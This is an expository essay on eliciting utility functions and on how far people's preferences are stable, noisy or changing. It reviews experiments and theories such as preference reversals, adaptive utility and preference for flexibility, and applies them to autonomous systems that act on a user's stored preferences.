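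They wanted to avoid sure amounts because people find certainty especially attractive. Farquhar describes an experiment in which many people preferred $45 for certain to an even chance of $100, but preferred a 1 in 20 chance of $100 to a 1 in 10 chance of $45. If $0 has a utility of 0, the first choice requires u(45) to be more than half of u(100), and the second requires it to be less than half. Most of the people who gave conflicting answers were mildly embarrassed when they found out, but very few wanted to change their answers. This counts against the hope that clients will correct their answers once they see the conflict.

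However, Andreoni and Sprenger (2011) found in *Uncertainty Equivalents* that expected utility described choices well when outcomes were far from certain, but failed near certainty for about 40 per cent of their subjects. An analyst who avoids sure options may therefore get usable answers from many people.

### Preferences built during the interview

Some inconsistencies don't involve probability. Slovic describes a choice between two highway safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When researchers asked people to choose, 67 per cent took the one that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one number missing and filled it in so that the two programmes were equally attractive. From the numbers they gave, only 4 per cent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

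Slovic's explanation is that a direct choice leads people to look for a good reason, such as saving more lives, while filling in a number makes them think about amounts. Analysts often get the scaling constants in a utility function by matching, as Keeney did with Nair. If the highway result carries over, a machine that uses such constants may give the most important attribute less weight than the informant would when choosing for herself.

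Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic found a similar conflict in a Las Vegas casino, where gamblers played with chips worth 25 cents. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other, a long shot, offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. People chose the two bets about equally often, but set a higher selling price on the long shot about 88 per cent of the time. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87 per cent still priced the long shot higher. Pricing in money seems to draw attention to the size of the prize. In another study, these reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent when the prizes were things such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners.

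The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this finding. They listed thirteen possible objections, designed experiments to address them, and still found the reversals. Other economists eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where people repeated the task, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. These people may have learned to report preferences they already had, or the penalties may have taught them to keep their answers consistent.

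Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering, at least when the options are complex or unfamiliar. They may start from a number in the question and adjust it, pick the option that is best on the most important attribute, or ignore what the options have in common. In *Prospect Relativity*, Stewart, Chater and colleagues found that the sure amount people considered equal to a gamble depended strongly on the options available to them. According to Farquhar, Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein held that analysts may inevitably shape the answers, since they choose the alternatives, the scales and the form of the reply.

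A stored answer therefore needs more context than a temperature reading does. Suppose the grocery system has recorded that the woman would pay $4 for punctual delivery. She may have said so when the screen also showed a $10 courier, and might have said $2 if the courier had been $3. Storing the question and the options with her answer would at least let a later user see how far the new situation differs from the original, but the system still couldn't predict from them what she would say in the new situation.

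Consistency checks may fail to reveal the problem. Farquhar warns that consistent answers to one kind of question can come from a convenient rule of thumb or a striking feature of the context. He recommends using more than one method so that the analyst has a chance to see any disagreement between them.

### What analysts can do about it

Wakker and Deneffe's remedy is the trade-off method, which measures utility without relying on the person's judgment of probabilities. In one of their experiments, participants imagined having symptoms of one of two diseases and choosing an operation before anyone could tell which disease it was. For disease 1, the common operation would give them five more years of life and the new one only two. For disease 2, the common operation would give them six years, and participants said how many years the new one would have to give to make the two operations equally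 good overall. The average answer was 11.3. The experimenters then repeated the question, each time replacing the common operation's years for disease 2 with the person's previous answer, and the average rose to 17.0, then 23.1, then 31.5.

Treat these averages as one person's answers, and write p and q for the weights she gives to disease 2 and disease 1. Her first two answers mean

p × [u(11.3) − u(6)] = q × [u(5) − u(2)]

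p × [u(17.0) − u(11.3)] = q × [u(5) − u(2)]

The right-hand sides are the same, so the step from 6 to 11.3 years is worth as much to her as the step from 11.3 to 17.0. The weights drop out, so she may misjudge the probabilities or not know them, provided she gives them the same weight each time. If 6 years has utility 0 and 31.5 years has utility 1, the points in between have utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

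Twenty of the participants also answered probability questions about their own figures. If they had followed expected utility theory, they would have given the same three numbers.

| Average years of life | Utility by the trade-off method | Average answer to the probability question |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 | 0.25 | 0.535 |
| 17.0 | 0.50 | 0.698 |
| 23.1 | 0.75 | 0.875 |

If the trade-off figures are correct, someone planning treatment from the right-hand column would greatly overvalue a short but certain survival. In a second experiment, about money, the probability answers were closer to the trade-off figures, at 0.36, 0.56 and 0.79. Answers to the questions about sure amounts agreed with the trade-off method within the margin of error for money, but not for years of life. The distortion evidently varies with the subject matter, so an analyst cannot measure it in one area and apply the same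 correction in others.

The trade-off method also has drawbacks. It takes more questions, and two gambles are harder to compare than a gamble and a sure amount. It also chains its questions, which leaves it open to the objection McCord and de Neufville raised. Because it asks people to fill in a missing amount, it may share the weakness of the matching questions about highway safety. Wakker and Deneffe hoped for the opposite, because the questions ask how much gain in one event makes up for a loss in another, and they considered this a natural way to weigh arguments.

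Analysts can also keep the usual questions and correct the answers. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) corrected them using prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people distort probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains. The correction removed the discrepancies between sure-amount and probability questions in their experiment. They proposed it for cases where the analyst cannot resolve the biases by talking with the client.

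The students in Murcia provided a harder test because they answered five kinds of question, giving ten pairs that could disagree. Without correction, six to nine of the ten disagreements were statistically significant, depending on the health state and the number of years. Correcting with Tversky and Kahneman's published estimates still left four to seven. When Bleichrodt and colleagues fitted the correction to the students' own answers, one to four remained, but such a fit takes time and extra questions. *Bias in Utility Assessments* reports that the size and even the direction of the bias can change when people see a starting number. The theory behind the correction is also disputed, since Andreoni and Sprenger's data led them to reject prospect theory's account of how people weight probabilities.

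Other analysts accept that people construct their preferences and think the purpose of the interview is to help them do it well. Slovic cites Philippe Delquié's view that decision analysis is basically about constructing preferences where the right choice is not obvious. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic wanted designers of public surveys to work as architects, helping to build a defensible statement of value, rather than as archaeologists uncovering one, as others had tried to do. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) extended the comparison in *Measuring Constructed Preferences* with a "building code", a set of guidelines for avoiding faults in the construction.

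This reply is the most convincing because it does not depend on finding a question free of influence, but it gives the analyst more responsibility. Slovic describes an argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean that if doctors' questions help to create patients' preferences about treatment, doctors should shape those preferences consciously and without dominating the patient. This takes a longer and more involved conversation than usual, and the quality of the result depends on it. A patient who has worked out good reasons for a decision may also find it easier to accept the consequences.

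### From one decision to years of them

When the client is present, it hardly matters whether she had a preference before the interview, because by the end she has one and can explain it. An autonomous system receives the numbers without her reasons. When it encounters an option that nobody discussed, it has to apply a preference she formed for different options, because she is not there to form a new one.

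Sensitivity analysis can show that biased answers do not matter to a single decision, but a system that keeps meeting new options will eventually face some that are nearly equal in value. In the grocery example, the constants of 0.6 and 0.2 came from probability questions. If her answers were too high and the constants should have been 0.35 and 0.1, the function would be 0.35u₁ + 0.1u₂ + 0.55u₁u₂. The reliable third courier would then score 0.49 instead of 0.59, slightly below courier A at 0.5. Choosing the wrong courier for one delivery makes very little difference to her. If a system made the same error on every order for three years, the losses would add up, because a bias, unlike random noise, does not average out.

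Better questions can reduce that problem before the system starts, but they help much less with small worlds. Jones, in the showroom, can take into account a telephone call about an ill relative, but a system with a fixed number for the convertible can do so only if the analyst thought to ask about illness. The longer the system runs, the more of the hidden probabilities will have changed.

When a choice has immediate results, a person's tastes need to last only until she has enjoyed or regretted those results. Long-lived outcomes require March's guess about future preferences even when people make the decision, as the ministry did with Mexico City's airports. An autonomous system adds a stream of new decisions, all based on the same old guess. Its actions may also affect the tastes it takes as given, as when months of substituted tea led the woman to prefer tea. Even a careful first interview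 cannot rule this out, because the new tastes do not exist at that point.

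## How much do people's preferences change, and how much of that is noise?

To find out whether someone's preferences have changed, a researcher has to ask the same question at least twice. Some answers will differ even if the preferences haven't changed. If most of the differences are response noise, an analyst can ask more questions at the start and average the answers. But if most reflect real changes, the stored utilities are going out of date, and averaging only mixes old preferences with new ones.

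### Choosing between kidney patients

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. They saw eight facts about each patient, including the years of life the transplant would add, the time spent waiting, the number of child dependents and any past violent crimes. Participants could complete up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, about two days apart. The results cover only the 404 people, out of 1,410 who started, who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

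Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the facts and the patients' positions on the screen each time to make repeats harder to recognize. Response stability is the share of a person's answers to a given comparison that match their most common answer. Someone who chose patient A eight times out of ten has a stability of 0.8, and the lowest possible value is 0.5. On average, between 6 and 20 per cent of answers went against the person's usual choice, depending on the comparison. If someone goes against their usual choice 10 per cent of the time, two of their answers picked at random will conflict about 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9).

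Answers were steadiest when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. People switched more when the facts were evenly divided, and also if they relied on many of the facts or took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues infer that the switching is more than random noise, since it depends on how people think. The link with difficulty does not show this, however. To measure difficulty, they assume that a person gives each fact a weight and that

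ln(P(A) / P(B)) = Σ weight × (A's value − B's value)

where P(A) and P(B) are the chances that she picks each patient. If the sum comes to 3, she picks A 95 per cent of the time. If it comes to 1, she picks A only 73 per cent of the time, although her weights are exactly the same. Steady preferences with some noise would therefore also produce more switching in hard comparisons.

A smaller study from the same research group rules out some simple kinds of noise. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran up to ten sessions over two weeks and analysed 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another. In the second experiment, people kept to their usual choice at least 99 per cent of the time in three comparisons on which nearly everyone agreed, and 86 to 88 per cent of the time in three that divided them. Only 5 of the 52 never switched. Accidental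 choices can't explain much of the switching, because people had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2 per cent of the time. Haste is not a good explanation either, because in the three divisive comparisons people took longer when they went against their usual choice. In one of these, they averaged 13.7 seconds when they went against it and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it.

People switched their answers most often when their weights rated the two patients nearly equal. Boerstler and colleagues point out that such a person may be indifferent between the patients, in which case her way of deciding has not changed. Close comparisons also reveal the most about a person's trade-offs, so an analyst depends most on the answers that are least reliable.

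### Did the weights change?

A person may also come to weigh the facts differently in every case, including those she sees only once. To look for this, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. They then had the models from two sessions predict her choices in 10,000 random comparisons. Model stability is the agreement between the two, corrected for chance:

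model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the models agree on 80 per cent of comparisons and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, model stability is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Model stability tended to be lower when sessions were further apart, as one would expect if people's preferences were gradually changing, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

A model fitted to only sixty answers is imprecise, so the models from two sessions will differ somewhat even if the person's preferences never change. Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect with simulated participants who followed a fixed rule. The rule gave the kidney to the patient who had waited longer or, if the waits were equal, to the one with more elderly dependents, and so on down a list. The researchers applied the rule to the comparisons the real participants had seen and fitted models to the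 results in the same way. In the second experiment, models of the rule agreed with one another on 88.6 per cent of comparisons, while models of a real person agreed on 79.6 per cent. More than half of the disagreement between a real person's models would therefore have occurred even if the person had answered consistently. The other nine percentage points could be change, noise or both, because the simulated participants never made mistakes. Simulated participants who made mistakes at a realistic rate would have been a better control.

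Models of two different people agreed on 73.4 per cent of comparisons, so people seemed to resemble their past selves only slightly more than they resembled strangers. The difference was small partly because the researchers used all of each person's sessions to fit the models that compared different people, so those models had more data and were steadier.

Keswani and colleagues also split their participants at the median of each measure, so "unstable" in this table means in the less stable half of the group.

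| Answers to repeated comparisons | Models from different sessions | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few facts, and increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more facts, then moved towards the most important one |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many facts throughout, with little change in their weights |
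| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many facts, with weights that shifted from session to session |

The people who came to rely on one fact may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have grown tired and wanted to save effort. An AI system should follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but the choices look the same in both cases. The researchers regard this as a basic limit of learning preferences from choices alone.

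They then trained small neural networks on each person's answers and tested them on answers they had held back. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. GPT-2, an early language model trained on everyone's answers together, had a gap of 5 points but did worse than the networks for every group. No model can predict random answers, so noise alone would produce such a gap. Better evidence of change comes from networks trained on one session and tested on later ones. For people who were unstable on both measures, errors increased with the number of questions since training in three tests out of four. But the whole study took little more than eight days for those who finished it, and the decisions were hypothetical, so it cannot show how much preferences change in a year.

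### Thirteen weeks of life events

Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) collected a longer record of everyday preferences for *HorizonBench*, a test of whether AI assistants notice when a user's preferences have changed. To make the test's rates of change realistic, they gave 160 people seven surveys over 13 weeks and collected 83,024 ratings on a seven-point scale. Each survey covered 52 standing preferences, on matters such as food, daily routine and risk. Participants also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, and chose and rated six of their own preferences that it might affect. In the next survey, they said whether the experience had happened and rated the six preferences again.

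The researchers had all the ratings they needed for 470 events that had happened or were under way. They counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points, and 17.5 per cent of events met this standard (95 per cent confidence interval 13.2 to 21.9 per cent). The ratings that moved changed by 3.64 points on average. The share of events that count depends heavily on the threshold. It would be 45.7 per cent with a threshold of two points and 6.6 per cent with a threshold of four.

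How often would ratings move this much without any event? Li and colleagues give no such figure beside their 17.5 per cent, but a rough calculation shows why it matters. Suppose that nothing has changed and that each rating has a chance q of moving three points or more through noise, independently of the others. The chance that two to five of the six move is

1 − (1 − q)⁶ − 6q(1 − q)⁵ − q⁶

Noise would produce an apparent change after about 3 per cent of events if q is 5 per cent, and after nearly 18 per cent if q is 13 per cent, which would account for the entire observed rate. A bad mood that lowers several ratings at once could produce the same rate with a smaller q.

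The data could help settle this. The researchers left out events that people had cancelled or delayed, but those people also rated six preferences twice, two weeks apart, with no event in between. If their ratings changed much less than other participants' ratings, the events probably caused the difference. The comparison would be imperfect, because the disappointment of a cancelled holiday may itself change what someone wants. The 52 standing preferences could provide another comparison, since most were unrelated to the planned event. Nearly all participants were under 40, and 87 per cent worked in data annotation or AI training, so the rates may differ for other people.

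### Attitudes to risk over years

For changes over years, the best evidence concerns willingness to take risks, which analysts need to know whenever they build a utility curve from gambles. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 33 long-running surveys that had put the same questions to the same people more than once. The data covered 579,114 people and 358 measures of three kinds:

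- people's own ratings of how willing they are to take risks
- reports of how often they do risky things, such as drinking or smoking
- behavioural tasks, such as choosing between gambles.

The analysis separates noise from change by measuring how the correlation between two sets of answers falls as the interval between them grows. Noise lowers the correlation equally whether the interval is a month or ten years, while real change lowers it very little at first and more as time passes. The statistical model estimates both effects. Its reliability estimate is the share of the differences between people that is not random error.

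Reliability averaged 0.61 for people's own ratings, 0.60 for reports of risky activities and only 0.25 for behavioural tasks. On this estimate, three quarters of the variation in a typical set of answers about gambles was error. Investment tasks were the most reliable of the behavioural tasks, at 0.33, and insurance tasks the least, at 0.21. For all three kinds of measure, correlations between repeated measurements fell substantially as the time between them grew, so people did change, though their differences from one another partly lasted. The fall was smaller for behavioural tasks because less of the variation in their results was reliable to begin with. Self-ratings were most stable in middle age.

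These figures suggest that one short set of gambles is an unreliable basis for a machine's utility function. An interview with consistency checks, like Keshavan Nair's at Woodward-Clyde, should be more reliable. Bagaïni and colleagues found that measures with several questions were considerably more reliable than those with one. But more questions of the same kind may not be enough. Scores from the three kinds of measure had correlations of about 0.1 or less with one another, and low reliability explained little of the weakness of these correlations. A client's answers about gambles may therefore predict poorly which risks she is willing to take elsewhere.

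Noise can also look like a preference. According to *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022), researchers often misread random choices as a preference for risk. For example, a cautious person who is too tired to think and picks at random will accept about half the gambles she is offered, many more than she would if she paid attention. A system that learned from those choices would infer that she had become more willing to take risks.

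Correlations also don't detect changes that are the same for everyone. If a financial crisis made everyone more cautious by the same amount, people would keep their places relative to one another and the correlation would not fall, but every utility function stored before the crisis would be wrong.

### Treatment decisions made in advance

In an advance directive, a person records which medical treatments she would accept or refuse if she became unable to decide. The directive is one of the closest human parallels to a fixed model, because other people act on the recorded preferences when they can no longer ask her.

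*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that asked a total of 5,711 patients about their goals or preferences at least twice. In ten of the studies, more than half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Earlier reviews found preferences to be stable, but they relied on studies that assessed patients only twice, a short time apart. Among the 15 studies that the new review rated as good, the share of patients who changed was 7 percentage points higher for each additional assessment.

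Murali and colleagues take this as a sign that preferences are highly dynamic and that infrequent assessments miss much of the change. Noise would create the same pattern, because they counted a patient as unstable after a single change. Suppose every patient has a settled preference between two treatments but gives the opposite answer 10 per cent of the time. With two assessments, 18 per cent of patients would appear to change their preference, and with seven, the most in any of the studies, 52 per cent would.

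Real drift should depend on how much time passes as well as on how often someone asks. The review found no significant link between instability and the length of a study, and in one study that assessed patients twice over six years, fewer than a quarter changed their goals. This is consistent with noise causing a good part of the change. However, 15 studies of different illnesses are too few to rule out an effect of time, and temporary changes would not build up over the years anyway. In another study the review mentions, terminally ill patients reported their will to live every 12 hours, and it rose and fell with their health and mood.

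Noise cannot explain all the changes either, because some followed a pattern. Patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. Those who felt hopeless tended to move towards valuing quality of life over length of life, and those who misunderstood their prognosis tended to move towards aggressive treatment. The last group may want the same basic things as before and only be mistaken about their chances.

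The preferences of people who are not seriously ill seem more stable. In Granada, 85 people aged 65 or over answered questions about treatment in six imagined illnesses, and 86 per cent gave the same preferences 18 months later, according to *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013). Illness and the death of a relative made a change more likely. The study assessed preferences only twice, so it may have missed some changes.

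Stability also depends on what the question is about. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* reports on frail older people who rated the importance of six goals three times over 24 weeks. The importance of being comfortable stayed the same for 86 per cent of them, but the importance of extending life stayed the same for only 61 per cent. The same people answered both questions at the same times, so general carelessness cannot explain the difference. Someone drawing up a directive, or a utility function, could record the importance of comfort with more confidence than that of a longer life.

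### Repeats, reasons and outside events

The most direct way to measure noise is to repeat a question within one sitting, when preferences have had little time to change. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two answers to the same question differ 12 per cent of the time within a session and 18 per cent a month apart. A first estimate would attribute 12 percentage points to noise and 6 to whatever happened during the month. Both kidney studies included repeats within a session, but their stability scores combine these with repeats across sessions.

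This test can underestimate or overestimate noise. People who remember their earlier answer may repeat it without thinking, which makes noise look rarer than it is and change look more common. A mood that lasts all afternoon has the same effect, because it influences both answers in one session and neither answer in the next. The test can also mistake change for noise, because people can change their minds within the hour for good reasons. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about who should receive a kidney and why. Four of them changed their view of whether a fact mattered while they were explaining it. One had said that a patient's ability to work should not count, then began to treat it as a sign of the patient's quality of life. If that person had answered the same question before and after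 the change, the test would have counted the difference as noise.

The interviewers knew better because they heard the reason. Asking for reasons can distinguish a considered change from a slip, and Li and colleagues invited participants to explain any rating that differed by two points or more from their own forecast. But reasons are not always accurate. At the end of their five sessions, participants in the larger kidney study said how much each fact had influenced them. Those with the steadiest answers had relied on few facts in their choices but named more as important. A missing reason also proves little, because the woman who has lost her taste for coffee may be unable to explain a real change in her preference.

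Researchers can also check whether answers move with something outside the survey. In *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022), 2,266 people made daily choices about risk and about waiting for money during the Covid pandemic. Their caution and patience varied with the daily change in the number of Covid patients in hospital. Random errors would not follow hospital figures, so at least part of the movement was a real response to events. That response could reflect a change in people's tastes or only in their beliefs about the dangers ahead, and it may not last. If caution rises and falls with the hospital figures, a utility function updated in a bad week could be wrong again a month later.

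## Can a fixed function allow for change that is foreseen?

In the pandemic survey, people's caution rose and fell with the number of Covid patients in hospital. An analyst could treat this as a change of preferences every few days, or could include the number of patients in the description of each outcome. An evening in a crowded restaurant then has a lower utility when hospitals are full than when they are quiet, and one function covers the whole pandemic without revision. Defenders of the fixed model can treat other apparent changes the same way, by adding the time, the circumstances or even the person's future tastes to the description of the outcomes.

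### New facts and richer outcomes

Learning a fact changes only the probabilities of outcomes, so a fixed utility function can account for it without describing the outcomes in more detail. In an example from *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023), a person who learns the winning lottery number comes to prefer one ticket to another, although she values winning as much as before.

Changes in circumstances take more work. The analyst can store separate values for a late delivery on quiet evenings and on evenings with guests, rather than one average, and let the system read the grocery customer's calendar. *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (Houlding, 2008) also describes models that keep a short summary of earlier results and let the value of later ones depend on it. If a second fish dinner in a row is worth less to the customer, the system could record how long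 ago she last ate fish. Values can also vary with age, so a system that shops for parents who know their baby will move from milk to solid food can hold different values for each month.

Stigler and Becker applied this approach even to heroin addiction. They proposed that an addict wants euphoria all along, and that each dose makes later euphoria harder to produce. Strohmaier and Messerli find it more plausible that the addict's basic preferences change, because heroin interferes with the nervous system on which preferences depend.

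Someone building a machine can accept the less plausible account if the machine chooses well, but the informant still has to supply a value for each extra outcome.

### Keeping options open

Future tastes are the most ambitious addition. Suppose the woman has to decide now what the system should stock for a dinner several months away. She thinks she is equally likely to want either fish or steak by then, with these invented utilities:

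| Her taste on the night | Fish | Steak |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers fish | 10 | 4 |
| Prefers steak | 2 | 8 |

Fish only: ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6

Steak only: ½ × 4 + ½ × 8 = 6

Both: ½ × 10 + ½ × 8 = 9

With both in the freezer, she can eat whichever she prefers on the night. Keeping both options is therefore worth 3, and she should accept any loss smaller than that to do so. The table stays the same even when her taste changes her choice of dinner, so a system with a fixed function can do this calculation.

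Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, gave the general theory. He considered choices between menus, which are sets of options from which a person will later pick one. If she knew her later taste, she would value each menu at the utility of its best option, so a menu of fish and steak would be worth no more to her than the better of the two dishes alone. If she prefers that menu to either dish alone, she must be unsure what she will want.

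The theorem applies to a finite set of options and requires three things of the person:

- She can rank all the menus consistently.
- Adding an option never makes a menu worse.
- If adding certain options to a menu gains her nothing, adding them to a longer version of that menu gains her nothing either.

For example, if cod adds nothing to a menu of fish fingers, it adds nothing to a menu of fish fingers and steak. A person who meets these conditions chooses as if she had a list of possible future tastes and valued each menu by

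V(menu) = Σ Pr(taste) × (utility of the best option on the menu, given that taste)

The flexible airport strategies in Mexico City were menus in this sense. If the Director of Airports had foreseen that he might come to care more about noise, this formula would have given extra value to the strategies that let him act on that change.

An analyst who wants to use the formula has to find out which tastes belong on the list, but many lists can fit the same choices. Suppose a woman chooses between menus made up of fish, steak and pasta, and always prefers the longer menu. She may foresee three possible tastes, each favouring one dish and rating the other two equally. Or she may foresee three tastes that each rank all the dishes from best to worst: fish, pasta, steak; steak, fish, pasta; and pasta, steak, fish. If the dishes in each ranking have utilities 2, 1 and 0, both lists imply that she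 prefers longer menus.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, solved this problem by putting lotteries on the menus. In a version of their example, the menu offers fish or a coin toss between steak and pasta. The analyst asks whether adding a coin toss between fish and steak would benefit her. If each of her possible tastes favours one dish and rates the others equally, she gains nothing. But if she might value steak at 2, fish at 1 and pasta at 0, the new toss would then be worth 1.5 to her, against 1 for either existing option. Her answer therefore rules out one of the lists. Dekel and colleagues proved that essentially only one list fits, provided that each later taste obeys expected utility. Their main condition on her choices is the mild one that she neither gains nor loses from being allowed to pick at random among the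 items already on a menu.

The probabilities are harder to find. Suppose the chance that she will prefer fish is 0.8 instead of 0.5. Suppose also that her utilities are 6.25 for fish and 2.5 for steak if she prefers fish, and 5 for fish and 20 for steak if she prefers steak. A menu with only fish is still worth 6, one with only steak 6, and one with both 9. We therefore cannot tell from her choices between menus whether she expects to want steak on half of such nights or on a fifth of them.

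Dekel and colleagues suggest measuring a person's possible future tastes against something whose value does not depend on them, such as money. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, instead lets her choice of menu depend on observable information, such as a doctor's advice about her diet. Ahn and Sarver also use her later choices from the menu. If she correctly anticipates those choices, they and her choice of menu together determine the probabilities of her future tastes.

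Kreps's diner chooses a menu once and a dish once, but an autonomous system faces such choices repeatedly. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility*, by Krishna and Sadowski, extends the theory to cases like saving, where each choice affects the options available later. In the published version, the likely tastes depend on an observable state of the world, and the next state depends only on the present one. The mathematics can therefore cover an unlimited number of steps, as long as tastes follow this kind of pattern.

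### Finding out what one likes

Kreps's diner knows her taste by the time she picks a dish. People often have to try something first. In 1975 Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot proposed a theory of adaptive utility for such cases, in which a person is uncertain about her own utility function and learns about it from experience. In Houlding's version, an unknown quantity θ stands for her true tastes, and the adaptive utility of an outcome is

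Σ Pr(θ) × u(outcome | θ)

Each experience changes the probabilities of the possible values of θ, as new evidence would for any other uncertain fact. A change in what she chooses is then a kind of factual learning about herself.

Houlding's example is a woman buying fruit for lunch who has often eaten apples but never a banana. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an apple is worth 6 to her and a banana is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. The banana has an expected utility of 5, so for a single lunch she should buy the apple. Over two lunches, apples are worth 12 in total. If she tries a banana on the first day, she can choose the better fruit on the second:

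5 + (½ × 10 + ½ × 6) = 13

Over five lunches, trying a banana first is worth 37, compared with 30 for eating only apples. A system that stored only the average value of a banana, 5, would never buy one. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, call such early exploration a form of investment that yields information.

There is some evidence that shoppers behave this way. Houlding describes a study by Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane of laundry detergent purchases by 3,000 American households over three years. A model in which shoppers took the value of learning into account described their purchases slightly better than one in which they chose whatever seemed best at the time. *Sequential adaptive utility decision making for system failure correction* (Houlding and Coolen, 2007) applies the same reasoning to engineering decisions where nobody yet knows how bad a failure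 will be.

Adaptive utility assumes that a person's true tastes stay constant while she learns about them. Cyert and DeGroot thought the theory could explain fads as customers discovering what they like, but Houlding thinks fads more likely come from real changes in taste. The difference matters a great deal for a system that has been learning for a long time.

Suppose the grocery system starts with even odds that the woman likes coffee. If she likes it, she keeps 95 per cent of the coffee the system sends, and if she dislikes it, she keeps 20 per cent. She keeps 100 weekly deliveries and then stops liking coffee. Each delivery she kept multiplied the odds that she likes coffee by 0.95 / 0.2 = 4.75, and each one she returns divides them by 0.8 / 0.05 = 16. She would have to return 57 deliveries in a row, more than a year's worth, before the odds favoured her disliking coffee.

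The remedy is to allow for change from the start. If the system assumes a 1 per cent chance each week that she switches from liking coffee to disliking it, or back again, it adapts to her new taste within a fortnight, after two returned deliveries in a row. In this best case for a fixed model, the system adapts without anyone revising the function, which still assigns one value to coffee when she likes it and another when she does not.

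### When present and future tastes conflict

The woman with fish and steak in her freezer has no objection to either of her future tastes. But people sometimes foresee a taste they would rather not act on, and then their best plan today is one they will later want to abandon. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. Robert Strotz analysed it in 1955, and Peter Hammond illustrated it in 1976 with someone deciding whether to try an addictive drug. Suppose that today this person values trying the drug and then stopping at 10, never trying it at 6, and becoming addicted at 0. They know that once they have tried it, they will prefer to continue.

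She can respond in three ways. If she naively plans as though her present preferences will last, she tries the drug, intending to stop, and becomes addicted. She can bind her future self, perhaps by arranging that nobody will sell her a second dose, and then try the drug and stop. Or she can take her later choice as given and plan around it, so she never tries the drug. By her present utilities, binding herself is better than never trying the drug if the arrangement is reliable and lowers her utility by less than 4.

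A person who wants to bind herself prefers a shorter menu, which violates Kreps's condition that extra options never hurt. Dekel and colleagues drop that condition. Someone who fears being tempted by sweets on some days and by salty snacks on others could prefer a cupboard with fruit and sweets, or one with fruit and crisps, to a cupboard with all three. Choices like these can show which future tastes a person wants to be able to satisfy and which she wants protection from.

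An autonomous system can easily plan in the naive way. Houlding describes a proposal by the engineer Hans Witsenhausen, in which a planner assumes at each step that present preferences are permanent, then re-evaluates them at the next. Nobody has to forecast how preferences will change, but the planner may make early commitments that are hard to reverse. A system whose fixed function leaves out the change does not re-evaluate. It keeps carrying out the original plan, and if the woman cannot override it, the plan binds her whether or not she wanted it to.

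### The numbers somebody has to supply

To include foreseen changes, the analyst needs a list of them with probabilities. The probabilities can sometimes be rough. In the dinner example, if keeping both dishes lowers utility by 1 unit, it is worth doing whenever the chance that she will prefer fish lies between 1/6 and 5/6. Decisions with closer alternatives need better estimates, and the studies of changing preferences provide few, since most cover only weeks or make it hard to separate change from noise. In a talk on adaptive utility, Houlding listed the choice of initial probabilities among the unsolved issues.

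A taste missing from the list of possible tastes has a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. Ahn and Sarver show how to detect that a person overlooked a taste, but their method uses the choices she makes after she develops the taste.

The number of cases also grows quickly. If five aspects of a person's taste could each develop in three ways, there would be 3⁵ = 243 possible tastes. If each utility function took about fifty answers, the informant would have to answer some 12,000 questions, nearly all of them about tastes she does not have. The cases also multiply over time, since a taste that can develop in two ways each quarter has 2¹² = 4,096 possible histories over three years. The analyst can avoid most of this by assuming that the aspects are independent and that only the present taste matters, as in the coffee example. But then the model cannot represent someone who tires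 of fish only after several months of eating it, unless the analyst adds a summary of the past.

The utilities for different tastes must also be on a common scale. An analyst cannot tell from two travellers' utilities which of them likes Cardiff more, and the same is true of one person's present and future tastes. Doubling the utilities of the woman who prefers steak, from 2 and 8 to 4 and 16, does not change that taste. Yet stocking only fish now has a utility of 7 and stocking only steak has 10, so the system would stock steak. If the analyst halves the original utilities instead, fish has 5.5 and steak has 4, so the system would stock fish.

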